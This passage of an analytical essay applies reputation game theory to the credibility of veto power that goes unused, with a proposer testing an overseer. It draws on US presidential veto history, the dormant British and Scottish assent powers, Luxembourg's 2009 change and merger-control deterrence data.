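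The test does not restore a veto that has already stopped working. If the proposer's beliefs are accurate, 51 per cent of overseers have turned lenient by the fourteenth round. These lenient overseers accept 1, and the proposer keeps offering it. A proposal made as a test also takes effect if the overseer accepts it, even when a firm overseer does so by mistake.

A proposer that plans ahead has reason to test the veto threat sooner, because it can use the result in later rounds, as it did in the two-round model.

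### How many vetoes a fixed type needs

If the overseer's type never changes, she may need only a few vetoes in total. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. They define the long-lived player's "Stackelberg strategy" as the fixed course of action she would most like to commit to. For the lenient overseer, that would be to reject anything above 0.6, because the proposer would then offer exactly 0.6, the overseer's ideal point.

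Suppose opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always follows this strategy. Levine and Fudenberg proved that her payoff in any equilibrium then has a lower bound, and that as she becomes more patient, this bound approaches the payoff she would get with full commitment.

An overseer needs only a limited number of vetoes to establish her reputation. Suppose proposers initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that she always rejects demanding proposals, and each tests her with one only if it thinks a veto is less likely than not. When she vetoes a test, the proposer had given that veto a probability below 1/2, while an overseer who always rejects would have cast it for certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is such an overseer therefore more than doubles. After nine doublings it is above 1/2 and nobody tests her again, so she casts at most nine vetoes, whether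 the series lasts a hundred rounds or a million. (The same calculation, with quadrupling instead of doubling, gives Milgrom and Roberts's limit of four entrants for the chain store.) For a patient overseer, the loss from nine early vetoes is very small compared with what is at stake in all the later rounds.

Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs modifying when the two sides don't move at the same time, because different strategies can then look the same to an observer. With vetoes, for example, an overseer who would reject anything above 0.6 and one who would reject anything above 0.5 both accept 0.5. If proposers fear that the first overseer is as strict as the second, they may offer her 0.5 forever. She would prefer 0.6, but she can't show them that it would pass by how she responds to 0.5.

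The guarantee also depends on the relationship continuing. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that if the players' actions can end the relationship, the long-lived player secures the full commitment payoff only under certain conditions. This may apply to a company that can abolish its approval step.

### Reputations that rest on a bluff

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied the long run of such games when opponents see only a noisy signal of the long-lived player's actions. Her type is again fixed, either committed to one course of action or "normal", meaning she maximizes her own payoff. They proved that if she is normal, her reputation for being committed almost surely falls to zero.

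The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Every signal can occur whatever the players do, so no single signal proves anything.
- Opponents who see enough signals can work out from their frequencies which action she is taking.
- Opponents have a single best response to the committed behaviour, and that behaviour is not one that the normal type would choose in a single round against that response.

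The proof is by contradiction. If both types stayed plausible forever, opponents must have stopped being able to distinguish the two types' signals. They would then expect the normal type to behave just like the committed one, and would respond as if they faced the committed type. But the normal type does better against that response by behaving differently, so the opponents' belief would be wrong.

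Suppose a manager sends inadequate plans back, but plans also come back for other reasons, so the proposer can't be sure what she did. It sees a plan returned 90 per cent of the time if she is strict and 60 per cent if she lets inadequate plans through, and it expects a lenient manager to let them through every time. If her reputation, the probability the proposer gives to her being strict, is 0.99, one plan that doesn't come back lowers it only to 0.96. A single lapse is therefore tempting because it does her reputation little harm. If she makes a habit of it, her reputation falls below a half after roughly fifteen rounds on average.

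This seems to contradict the guarantee for patient players, which Fudenberg and Levine later extended to noisy signals. Cripps and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that the guarantee concerns the average payoff calculated at the start of the game, for a player who is patient enough given her initial reputation. However patient she is, her reputation eventually falls too low for the guarantee to cover the rest of the game.

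No schedule of vetoes would preserve a normal overseer's reputation for firmness, because she would sooner or later prefer to skip a veto. The theorem doesn't imply that an overseer who really is firm will lose her reputation, because her reputation doesn't tend to fall on average.

The theorem also doesn't cover every veto. Cripps and colleagues point out that when opponents see the overseer's actions exactly, her reputation can be permanent, because one departure exposes her and she knows it. A formal, published rejection comes close to this. But if the committed type is random, for example an overseer who rejects demanding plans three times in four, even public decisions are noisy evidence, since any single acceptance fits her policy. The assumption about frequencies also has to hold whatever the opponent does. It fails when the proposer offers 0.5, because both types then respond the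 same way. Compliant proposals can therefore stop the learning the theorem depends on and leave a lenient overseer's reputation unchanged.

### Replacement as a source of doubt

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about types. Unseen replacement does this. It wore down a good reputation in the fourteen-round example, but it can also repair a bad one.

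Suppose the manager has just accepted a testing proposal and shown that she is lenient. If she could never be replaced, a later veto would convince nobody that she is firm. But suppose the company has a 1 per cent chance of replacing her each week, and one manager in ten is firm. By the following week, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a firm manager is in the job. That is the same small chance as before, so by the same calculation it would take at most nine vetoes in a row to restore the reputation.

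Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, proved a general result about reputation when a long-lived player, here the overseer, is occasionally replaced at random without her short-lived opponents seeing it. They derived lower bounds on her payoff at the start and after any history that can occur. These bounds approach the full commitment payoff if she is very patient, replacement is rare enough relative to that patience, and opponents consider a sufficiently rich range of types. The first two conditions hold when the game is played very frequently, because replacement is then unlikely between one round and the next. The bounds don't specify how often she must veto, but under these conditions neither past leniency nor a long quiet spell can permanently ruin her prospects.

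If replacement is too common, a veto is worth very little. In the fourteen-round example, if a firm overseer had a more than 50 per cent chance of turning lenient each round, her veto would not secure even one moderate offer. *Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) finds a similar limit in a chain-store game where the chain switches at random between tough and weak. The chain cannot sustain any reputation for toughness unless its type is persistent enough. When it is, and as the number of markets grows, periods in which competitors enter alternate with periods in which they stay away.

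The alternation depends on lenient overseers continuing to receive demanding proposals, because a firm successor can then improve the reputation she inherits by rejecting the first one she sees. A player with a bad reputation doesn't always get such an opportunity. Levine (2021) studies an entry game with a "trap", in which a long-lived player with a good reputation is honest and keeps it, while one with a bad reputation stays stuck with it. For example, a shop that customers avoid can't show them that it has improved.

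### Short records

A proposer may know only the overseer's most recent decisions. Liu and Skrzypacz (2009) model this kind of limit in *Limited Records and Reputation*, where each short-lived opponent sees only the long-lived player's last K actions. They found that this greatly changes equilibrium behaviour. They also found a lower bound on the long-lived player's payoff that holds at any point in the game, whereas the earlier guarantee held only at the start.

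When a record covers only the last K rounds, an overseer's vetoes drop out of it as well as her lapses. Suppose the manager's system sees only her last ten decisions. In the 5 per cent example, her reputation would still be above a half in the eleventh round, but by then the veto is no longer on the record, so the system has to rely on what it believes about managers in general. If it thinks that most of them are lenient, it will test her then, three rounds earlier than a system that remembers the veto. To keep a veto always on the record, she would have to cast at least one in every ten rounds.

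The contents of the record matter as well as its length. If the log shows her decisions but not the plans, ten approvals of moderate plans look the same as ten approvals of outrageous ones. The system then can't apply the argument that approving moderate plans leaves her reputation unchanged.

*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) examines a different problem, which arises when the long-lived player can erase her records. In its model, opponents expect an honest player with a long lifespan to have a very long record, so they distrust anyone whose record is short. Trust then grows so slowly that the player gains little from building it. If her lifespan is long enough, her payoff at the start is close to the worst that opponents could impose, even if she is patient and nearly all players of her kind are honest. An overseer who can delete entries from her own log may therefore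 find that the remaining entries do little to make new proposers trust her.

### When paying attention is costly

The interval between tests depends on the 5 per cent chance of a change, which was an assumption. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) similarly object that theories in which offenders occasionally test a monitoring system that changes by itself do not explain why the monitoring changes, or how fast. In their own model, the monitor decides when to start and stop monitoring.

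A long-lived regulator faces a new firm each period. The firm decides whether to offend at the same moment as the regulator decides whether to inspect. The firm gains from offending only if the regulator isn't inspecting, and the regulator gains from inspecting only if the firm offends. The regulator earns a reward for each conviction and pays a cost for each inspection, plus a start-up cost when it inspects after a period of inactivity. Firms see only past convictions. For the manager, inspecting corresponds to reading a plan properly, and a conviction corresponds to vetoing a plan that deserved it. The start-up cost corresponds to the effort of catching up on suppliers and customers after weeks of not reading.

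After a conviction, firms know that the regulator was inspecting and think that it probably still is, so fewer of them offend. Dilmé and Garrett call this effect residual deterrence, a term they take from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. The effect fades because some firms do offend, which makes a period without a conviction mild evidence that the regulator is not inspecting. If no firm ever offended, such a period would be uninformative, like an approval that both types would give. By Bayes' rule, if the regulator doesn't change what it is doing, each period without a conviction multiplies the odds that it is inspecting by the probability that the firm did not offend. For example, if the perceived chance of inspection is 0.75 and one firm in ten offends, that chance falls to 0.73 after one period without a conviction and below a half after eleven. In the model it would fall faster, because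 more firms offend as they become less afraid.

Offending eventually returns to a baseline level and stays there until the next conviction. In one run that Dilmé and Garrett plot, deterrence lasts six periods, and the convictions come in periods 3, 14 and 18. To keep offending permanently below the baseline, the regulator would need another conviction before each spell of deterrence ended. It cannot schedule one, because a conviction requires a firm that offends.

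Deterrence is never complete in this model. If firms never offended, the regulator would stop inspecting to save resources, and firms would anticipate this and offend. The take-it-or-leave-it model did not have this problem because the overseer could judge a proposal without effort. If the manager has to spend an afternoon on each plan and is rewarded only for catching bad ones, she has no reason to keep reading after a year of flawless plans. A system that understands this has no reason to keep the plans flawless, so a veto that is never used cannot remain effective under these conditions.

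A conviction has lasting effects because of the start-up cost. A regulator that has already incurred it may keep inspecting while firms behave, to avoid incurring it again. As the cost approaches zero, so does residual deterrence. A higher start-up cost makes deterrence last longer after a conviction, but it also raises the baseline offence rate. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 to the regulator, an inspection costs 0.1, and next period's payoffs count for 95 per cent of this period's. The formula in *Residual Deterrence* then gives a baseline offence rate of 10 per cent with no start-up cost and 24 per cent with a start-up cost of 0.5. Dilmé and Garrett also show that when periods are short enough, a higher start-up cost raises average offending in the long run. A long spell of good behaviour after a conviction can therefore be a sign that the regulator is slow to restart inspections.

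They then ask whether the regulator should disclose when it inspects. With the same figures and a start-up cost of 0.5, firms would offend 10 per cent of the time after a period when they knew the regulator had inspected, and 60 per cent after one when they knew it had not. When periods are short enough, full disclosure raises the average offence rate. By this logic, a manager may face more bad plans if her system can see which plans she has opened than if it sees only her vetoes.

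The regulator described so far wants convictions for their own sake, but Dilmé and Garrett also consider one that cares only about preventing offences. If it is patient enough, it may inspect because it expects a conviction to deter later firms, and the same cycles can occur. In another equilibrium, which they call a "crime wave", every firm offends and the regulator never inspects, because firms would expect it to stop inspecting after any conviction and so would not be deterred by one. A manager in the same position would have no reason to read the plans, since the system would treat any veto as a one-off.

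## Political vetoes that were left unused

American presidents offer a partial test of these models, because Congress sends them bills every year and reporters record whether anyone expects a veto. The test covers only the first claim about disuse, that proposers stop believing in the veto. A president's ability to judge bills need not decline even if he vetoes none, because agencies and advisers still read each one and recommend what to do.

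### Eisenhower's one empty threat

Dwight Eisenhower never said "I will veto" of any particular bill, but Congress generally took his guarded hints seriously until he failed to carry out a threat in 1958. In *The Bait and Switch*, Jarvis (2016) summarizes his earlier finding that Congress then brought back issues that Eisenhower had blocked with threats and gave the president's views less weight on new ones. Eisenhower had to cast a number of vetoes before Congress respected his threats again.

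Eisenhower vetoed two housing bills in 1959. Gilmour's *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* describes how Congress started with as strong a bill as it could get, scaled it back after each veto, and on the third try passed a version that Eisenhower accepted. His administration had not clearly threatened either veto. In 1960 reporters heard Eisenhower tell the Senate minority leader that he needed only "one-third plus one", the share of one chamber that is enough to sustain a veto.

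Congress may simply have become more hostile. *Reagan's Trump Card* (Gattuso and Moore 1985), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that urged Ronald Reagan to veto more, describes Eisenhower as facing an increasingly antagonistic Congress. The November 1958 elections had greatly enlarged the Democratic majorities, and a more Democratic Congress would have revived old issues whatever it thought of his threats. But the same Congress sat through 1959 and 1960, so a further change in membership can't explain why it came to respect his vetoes again. Bryce Harlow, who had handled Eisenhower's relations with Congress, told Gattuso and Moore that the president had deliberately become more confrontational to "reestablish his declining power base". That fits Jarvis's account, although Harlow was speaking about 25 years later.

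Eisenhower's reputation fell after he failed to carry out a veto threat, so his case is better evidence about empty threats than about unused vetoes. In the simplest reputation model, one unfulfilled threat ruins a president's reputation for good. Eisenhower's recovered, so Congress must have allowed that a firm president might sometimes let a bill through, or that a president can change.

Jarvis also disagrees with the models about what a veto reputation consists of. The models define a firm president as one whose ideal point lies close to the status quo. Jarvis objects that when Eisenhower reminded Congress of his veto, he was telling it that he was willing to use the veto, not that his views had moved to the right. Congress can doubt that willingness even when it knows exactly what a president thinks of a bill.

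### Roosevelt's request for something to veto

Franklin Roosevelt is the standard example of a president who vetoed bills for the effect on Congress. According to the political scientist Richard Neustadt, whom Jarvis quotes, Roosevelt would sometimes tell his staff to find him "something I can veto" to remind members of Congress that he had the power. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* (2020) takes the story from another political scientist, Richard Watson, whose wording is almost the same as Neustadt's. Gattuso and Moore also cite Neustadt, but they give Roosevelt's words as "Find me a bill I can veto".

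The three versions therefore appear to repeat one report. None of them names the aide, the bill or the year. The story is plausible, since Roosevelt vetoed 635 bills in twelve years, but Neustadt seems to be its only source. Neustadt added that a president can rarely decide with only his reputation in mind.

Even if the story is true, these need not have been reputational vetoes. A president who asks his staff to find him a suitable bill to veto may just want one that he dislikes or doesn't care about. He would give up very little by vetoing it, and because a lenient president could do the same, the veto would be little evidence that he is tough.

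Gerald Ford's record is a better guide to whether frequent vetoes change later bills, though commentators disagree about it. He cast 66 vetoes in about two years. William Timmons, his chief liaison with Congress, believed that as a result Congress revised some 20 to 30 other bills enough for Ford to sign them. The political scientist Bruce Altschuler, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush makes history*, cites Ford as evidence that presidents who veto often are weak. Both could be right, since a president whom Congress consistently opposes has more bills to veto and may still gain something from each veto.

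### Clinton's changing credibility

Bill Clinton took office with a reputation for changing his mind, and his first veto threat probably made that reputation worse. In January 1994 he told Congress that he would veto any health bill that failed to guarantee every American private insurance. By the summer he was backing a much weaker proposal. No bill reached him, so he never had to decide whether to veto one, but Jarvis argues that the Republicans who won Congress that November had every reason to think they could safely challenge him.

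In the spring of 1995, Republicans in Congress challenged President Clinton with a bill to cancel spending that Congress had already approved. Clinton threatened a veto. Republicans then used the conference committee, where the House and Senate settle their differences, to move the bill further from what he wanted. He vetoed it on 7 June, the first veto of his presidency, and the two sides then negotiated a compromise.

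That veto didn't make his next threats credible. Jarvis reports that in the budget fight that autumn, Republicans did not believe Clinton would veto bills that funded government programmes, since he was a Democrat and wanted the programmes. The June veto was evidently too different to convince them, because it had protected spending, whereas a budget veto would interrupt it.

Events in 1997 came closer to the textbook pattern. Clinton threatened to veto an emergency spending bill because of unrelated provisions attached to it, and Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, suggested that he might be bluffing. Clinton vetoed the bill, and Congress quickly backed down. When he made similar threats in 1998, Congress took them seriously. Yet that same year, the chairman of the subcommittee responsible for agricultural spending expected him to sign the agriculture bill despite a threat,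 because shutting down the department would be "insanity". It is also unclear why anyone doubted Clinton in 1997, since he had vetoed emergency spending legislation two years earlier. Jarvis admits that these swings don't fit his account. The agriculture case at least suggests that members considered how much vetoing that particular bill would hurt Clinton, as well as his record.

Clinton's reputation for bluffing was mostly undeserved. Nobody keeps a central list of veto threats, so Jarvis compiled one from *The New York Times*, *Congressional Quarterly* and Clinton's public papers. He found 54 threats that reached an outcome. Congress gave in on 16, and the two sides compromised on 12. Clinton vetoed 24 bills and signed only two that Congress had left substantially unchanged. He therefore backed down on about 4 per cent of his threats, compared with an average of 8 per cent for modern presidents.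 Jimmy Carter backed down on two of his twelve.

Congress had made no real concession before 22 of the 24 vetoes. Jarvis thinks this was often because of what Congress wanted from the bill. In 1995, when Clinton had cast only one veto, Congress gave him nearly everything he asked for on telecommunications because the industry wanted a law. In 1996 it passed a ban on late-term abortion that it knew he would veto, tried to override him that September, shortly before the election, and did the same again in the next Congress. His threats were about equally credible on both subjects, but a veto threat has no force when Congress would rather have the veto than compromise.

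### Vetoes that everyone saw coming

The political scientists Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty modelled a "blame game" in which Congress provokes a veto to make the president look extreme. The model would be of minor interest if it accounted for only a few cases. Gilmour tried to find out how often Congress wants a veto. He took the bills that presidents vetoed in six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all under divided government, and read the news stories written when each bill passed. He excluded 23 vetoes that were minor or had left too little information, which left 78.

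For 30 of these, reporters or other observers had called a veto certain or expected. Another 17 passed despite a clear veto threat. Only 13 passed amid real doubt about what the president would do. The remaining 18 were either surprises or had the support of two-thirds of Congress, which made the president's view matter less.

Gilmour then checked whether the forecasts were accurate by reading the coverage of 86 fairly important and controversial bills that became law. Reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one had passed with a veto threat still in place. Presidents in these years seldom signed a bill that they were still threatening to veto when it passed, and people in Washington knew this.

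These findings weaken the idea that presidents use vetoes mainly to show Congress what kind of president they are, because Congress learns very little from a veto it already expects. Suppose Congress puts the chance of a veto at 95 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the veto can multiply the probability that the president is firm by at most 1/0.95, so a probability of 0.8 could rise to no more than about 0.84. But an unexpected signature could badly damage the president's reputation for firmness. Expected vetoes may therefore preserve that reputation without adding much to it.

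Congress can expect a veto without having staged it. Gilmour judged that Congress had probably staged 28 of the 78 vetoes for the benefit of voters, because they concerned popular issues on which a veto would hurt the president. These classifications are his own and are open to dispute. He thinks Republicans did not want Clinton to veto the 1995 spending bills and had overestimated their own strength, whereas Jarvis calls the same bills bait. Cameron, who studied 1945 to 1992, found only five clear blame-game vetoes.

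The sample also leaves out the bills that matter most for an unused veto, those that Congress changed or dropped because it feared one. If anything, Gilmour's 86 enacted laws suggest that members had good reason to believe a threat, and that many of the vetoes happened because members believed it and passed the bill anyway.

### Looking for the honeymoon

Researchers can test McCarty's honeymoon prediction, that Congress gives way less as a president's term runs out, without knowing why any single veto happened.

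Cameron and McCarty report that McCarty tested this with *Congressional Quarterly*'s presidential support scores, which measure how often the president won roll-call votes on which he had taken a clear position. McCarty found that average scores fell over time under divided government but not when one party held both branches, as his model predicts. Reagan's score, for example, fell in each year of his first term, when Democrats controlled the House, from 82.4 per cent in 1981 to 72.4 in 1982, 67.1 in 1983 and 65.8 in 1984, according to figures that Gattuso and Moore reproduce.

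Support scores are a rough measure because the president chooses when to take a position, and his score can fall because his party loses seats at the midterm elections or because he becomes less popular. McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, used data closer to the policies themselves. They treated each position a president announced between 1961 and 1986 as a vote in Congress, which let them place presidents and legislators on the same left–right line and measure how far each bill lay from the president. Cameron and McCarty count this study as further evidence for a honeymoon. Its results also strongly supported the basic structure of the take-it-or-leave-it model but rejected several of the model's predictions, perhaps because presidents influence what Congress proposes or because Congress is unsure what presidents will accept.

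Both studies concern how much time a president has left, not how long ago he last used his veto. For a president who rarely vetoes, the two explanations predict the same decline over time. To separate them, a researcher would need to compare presidents who had vetoed recently with presidents at the same point in their terms who had not.

### George W. Bush's five and a half years

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and cast his first veto on 19 July 2006. The Washington Times (2006) reported that by then he had signed more than 1,000 bills and made 141 veto threats without carrying out any of them. If disuse alone weakens a veto threat, the effect should be visible during this period.

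Complaints began early in Bush's presidency. After nearly sixteen months, Time's *That Yes Man In The White House* compared the veto to a nuclear weapon, which frightens people only if they think someone might use it. At the start of June 2002, Bush threatened to veto an emergency spending bill that, according to Los Angeles Times' *Bush Threatens to Veto Expanded Anti-Terror Bill* (2002), would cost $31 billion, $4 billion more than he had requested. Two weeks later, a newspaper quoted someone in Congress as saying that members heard the veto threats "but they just don't mean anything anymore". Jarvis, who repeats the remark without naming the speaker, takes it as evidence that Bush's unwillingness to use the veto had made his threats much weaker.

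Others were saying much the same as the anonymous source, whose remark alone would be weak evidence. In Government Executive's *Bush 'itching' to veto spending bills, aide says* (2002), the White House aide Nicholas Calio responds to talk that Congress was not taking veto threats on spending seriously. In July, The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Ink the Veto Pen* argued that Bush's threat had already lost some of its power. Many of these critics wanted him to veto more spending, so they had a reason to describe his restraint as weakness.

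Congress had also seen Bush back down from a veto threat. As a candidate in 2000, he had said he would veto the McCain-Feingold campaign finance bill, but he signed it in March 2002. Media Matters (2006), a liberal watchdog group, listed this among several bills that he had opposed and then accepted. When the anonymous member or aide spoke in June 2002, Bush had gone seventeen months without a veto and had recently broken a prominent promise to use one, so we can't tell from the remark which had damaged the credibility of his threats.

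There is also good evidence that the threats still worked on many bills. The Southeast Missourian's *Bush has yet to use veto thanks to GOP-led Congress* lists provisions that a possible veto had stopped. One would have made Iraq repay part of $18.6 billion in reconstruction money. Others would have eased restrictions on funding for international family planning groups or delayed a round of military base closures. The historian Julian Zelizer told History News Network that Bush had "vetoed things without vetoing them". But Matthew Spalding of the Heritage Foundation, looking at the same years, told *The Christian Science Monitor* that the veto power had "withered away from disuse".

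#### How many threats did he make?

Any judgment of this record depends partly on the number of threats, and published counts differ widely. Jarvis gives "some 140" by mid-2006, while the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for Congress, finds only 12 in all of Bush's first six years. A White House table from November 2007 helps explain the difference.

| Years | White House count | Of these, made by Bush himself | Congressional Research Service count | Vetoes |
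|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2003–04 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2005–06 | 63 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 2007–08 | 121 (to 8 November 2007) | 52 | 107 | 11 |

The first three rows of the White House count add up to 145. The newspapers' figure of 141 evidently also came from the White House, since The Christian Science Monitor's *Bush makes first veto on stem cells* attributes it to Bush's press secretary, Tony Snow. The White House wanted a high number because it meant its table to show that Bush had used threats consistently with both parties.

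The Congressional Research Service counted only formal written statements and left out those on appropriations bills, which fund the government each year. Both its count and the White House's included threats in which advisers said only that they would recommend a veto, so those threats do not explain the gap between the counts. The missing appropriations bills are probably the main reason, since many of Bush's early threats were about spending, but they may not explain all of it. Appropriations made up about a quarter of his written statements, or roughly 160 over eight years. If he issued them evenly, about 120 came in the first six years, which is fewer than the gap of 133. The White House therefore probably also counted spoken threats, or more than one threat in a single statement.

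Both counts can be correct, but neither measures how many threats were empty. Jarvis notes that Congress killed many, though not all, of the provisions or bills that had drawn veto threats from Bush, and a threat that made Congress back down was not empty.

Members of Congress also had reason to treat the president's own threats differently from those of his advisers. The Congressional Research Service found 24 written threats in Bush's own name during his eight years in office, excluding those on appropriations bills. Eight of the bills reached his desk, and he vetoed seven. Of the 94 bills that drew threats only from his advisers, 17 reached him and he vetoed one. These figures do not show whether Congress had changed some of the bills he signed to meet the objections, as it may have, and most of the threats date from his last two years. Still, a member could reasonably discount a statement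 that "senior advisers would recommend a veto" without concluding anything about threats from the president himself.

#### Was it just his own party?

A rival explanation for the missing vetoes is that Republicans controlled Congress for most of the period. Their leaders tried to pass bills that Bush would sign, and The Vindicator's *With first veto, president blocks research funding* reports that they typically changed bills to his liking after a threat. Rahm Emanuel, a leading House Democrat, said in The Washington Times (2007) that Republicans had behaved "like Play-Doh in his hands". Threats and vetoes both rose sharply when Democrats took over both chambers in January 2007.

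Party control does not fully explain the unused vetoes. Democrats gained the Senate in June 2001, after Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party (National Journal, 2002), and held it until January 2003. The complaints of 2002 were therefore made while Democrats controlled one chamber, although every bill still had to pass a Republican House. Other presidents also vetoed many bills when their own party controlled Congress. Roosevelt vetoed more than 600 bills despite huge Democratic majorities, although many were private bills for individual claimants. Carter vetoed 31 bills from a Democratic Congress.

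The explanation is still good enough to make Bush's first six years a poor test of whether disuse weakens veto threats. A friendly Congress has little reason to find out whether a president would veto a bill it doesn't want to pass. In the terms of the take-it-or-leave-it model, Bush and the Republican leaders often wanted similar enough policies that the veto didn't matter.

The bill that ended the streak would have expanded federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Before the veto, the Republican congressman Jack Kingston warned that if Bush let the bill through, he would "never be able to veto anything" and would lose his bargaining chips. An override attempt failed by 51 votes (*Stem Cell Bill Vetoed; Override Effort Fails*, Los Angeles Times, 2006). By December 2007, the columnist Helen Thomas, no admirer of Bush, thought his veto threats were working very well. Her *Bush Happy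 to Govern by Veto* (2007) credits them with defeating the Democrats' year-long effort to set a timetable for leaving Iraq.

So Bush could still use the veto after five and a half years without one. It is harder to conclude that the stem cell veto restored his credibility, as Kingston hoped, because by the time Thomas wrote, Bush had vetoed at least four more bills and faced a different Congress. Congress eventually overrode four of his twelve vetoes. The overrides reflect a lack of support in Congress rather than doubt about his willingness to veto, since he had already vetoed those bills.

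Barack Obama's first term looks similar. He vetoed only two minor bills in four years. In December 2011 he signed a defence bill that he had threatened to veto, and when he threatened to veto the next year's version, The Washington Times (2012) reported that Congress was indifferent. As with Bush in 2002, the indifference followed both a long period without vetoes and a threat that the president had not carried out. Obama vetoed ten bills in his second term.

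### Powers that nobody used for a generation or more

The British monarchy has gone far longer than Bush did without vetoing a bill. British bills become law only with the monarch's assent, and the last monarch to refuse it was Queen Anne, who in March 1708 rejected a bill to create a militia in Scotland. When Hamilton described the king's reluctance to refuse bills, the power had already gone unused for eighty years.

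No statute has abolished the monarch's power to veto bills. Lawyers attribute its disappearance to a constitutional convention, which Vermeule's *Conventions in Court* defines as an unwritten but obligatory custom. One of his leading examples is the rule that the monarch acts only on the advice of ministers. Those ministers normally control the House of Commons, so they rarely have reason to advise rejecting a bill it has passed. Three centuries of assent made Parliament doubt that a monarch would be willing to refuse a bill, and also led people to believe that a monarch was no longer entitled to.

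The American veto might have shrunk in a similar way. Gattuso and Moore describe how early presidents reserved it for bills they thought unconstitutional, until Andrew Jackson began to reject bills he merely considered unwise. All the presidents up to 1865 together vetoed 57 bills, while Grover Cleveland later vetoed 414. Cameron and McCarty are more cautious about whether the early restraint was a real norm. They suggest checking whether bills that the president opposed became law more often before the restraint broke down, as they should have if it was a norm.

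Jackson could widen the use of a dormant power because the constitution gave it to him in plain terms and Congress could not easily take it back. A dormant power was also used in Scotland. Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998 lets a UK minister stop a Scottish Parliament bill from receiving royal assent, for instance if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe it would adversely affect how the law works in areas reserved to the United Kingdom. No minister used this power for more than twenty years, until the Scottish Secretary, Alister Jack, blocked a bill in January 2023 that would have made it easier for people to change their legal sex. The Scottish government challenged his decision in court, lost that December and did not appeal, and the bill never became law.

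A veto can keep its legal force through a long period of disuse and still fail to deter legislators. The power to block bills had plainly survived, but the threat of using it may no longer have been credible, because the Scottish Parliament passed the bill anyway. Its members may have doubted that the UK government would act, thought that the bill fell outside section 35, or been willing to accept a dispute.

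Congress used to write clauses into statutes that let it cancel executive actions without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this device, known as the legislative veto, in 1983. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that Congress had failed to use the legislative veto effectively before then, but that it never really disappeared in practice.

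The monarch's power lapsed because people came to treat its non-use as a rule against using it. Section 35 faced no such rule. A recent statute set out when a minister could use it, the minister belonged to an elected government that was prepared to defend him, and twenty years without an order could mean that no Scottish bill had provoked one. The Scottish Parliament's lack of power to repeal section 35 also mattered.

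Luxembourg's constitution required the Grand Duke to approve laws as well as promulgate them, and everyone expected him to do both routinely. In December 2008 Grand Duke Henri announced that his conscience would not let him approve a bill to legalize euthanasia. The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, also opposed the bill, but he proposed changing the constitution so that laws no longer needed the Grand Duke's approval. Parliament made the change in March 2009, which left Henri with a duty to promulgate laws and no power to refuse them. The euthanasia bill took effect the same month.

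After that announcement, nobody could have doubted that Henri was willing to use his veto. Parliament removed the power because his threat had become credible. If he had kept approving every bill, he would probably have retained the veto but never been able to use it.

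## What enforcement records and laboratory games show

Presidential vetoes involve different bills, Congresses and elections, so it is hard to tell how one veto affected the next proposal. Authorities that review mergers or enforce pollution rules make the same kind of decision many times, in many places at once, so researchers can compare how firms behaved after strict and lenient years.

### Blocked mergers and settled ones

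Merger control is a veto in the strict sense, because firms that want to combine notify a competition authority, which can block the deal before it happens. The authority can also clear the deal, clear it while promising to watch the merged firm, or negotiate a settlement in which the firms, for example, sell some of their shops in return for approval. Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros (2008) asked which of these decisions discouraged later mergers in *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow*.

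A blocked merger earns the firms nothing. A settlement should let them keep the profit that comes from greater efficiency, and outright clearance also lets them keep any profit that comes from weaker competition. Firms don't know exactly which mergers the authority will allow, so they have to infer this from its decisions on other firms' deals. A rise in blockings should deter them from proposing mergers. A rise in settlements could also deter them if the authority is settling cases it used to clear, but could encourage them if it is settling cases it used to block.

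The data contain 198 observations, each for one jurisdiction in one year, from 28 jurisdictions between 1992 and 2005. On average, firms notified 389 mergers a year, and the authority blocked 1.8 and settled 5.9. The study compares the number of notifications each year with the authority's average number of blockings and settlements over the previous two years, allowing for economic growth, the stock market, legal changes and the number of earlier mergers.

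When blockings rose by 10 per cent, notifications fell the next year by between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent, depending on the statistical method. When settlements rose, notifications did not fall, and in one of the four main versions of the analysis they increased. Promises to watch the merged firm had no detectable effect. The study also includes an estimate that each extra blocking reduced notifications by at least 43, but this can't apply everywhere, because Denmark averaged only about 12 notifications a year, compared with 2,766 in the United States.

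The main threat to a causal reading is that mergers come in waves. A busy year gives the authority more deals to block, and a quieter year may follow even if no firm noticed the blockings. Seldeslachts and colleagues controlled for earlier notifications and, in three of the four versions, used past values of some variables as stand-ins for figures that the wave might have distorted. The standard check on these stand-ins gave a perfect score each time, but this offers limited reassurance because the check tends to do so when there are too many stand-ins for it to find a fault. The version without stand-ins gives the largest estimate, but it has a known bias.

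The study also counts proposals without examining their content. A firm that gave up on buying its closest rival and bought a less threatening company instead would still notify one merger, so the study misses much of what Friedrich meant by anticipated reactions. In *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy*, Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts argue that the number of proposals indicates changes in policy better than the mix of proposals does. But the number cannot show whether the mergers that firms abandoned would have been harmful.

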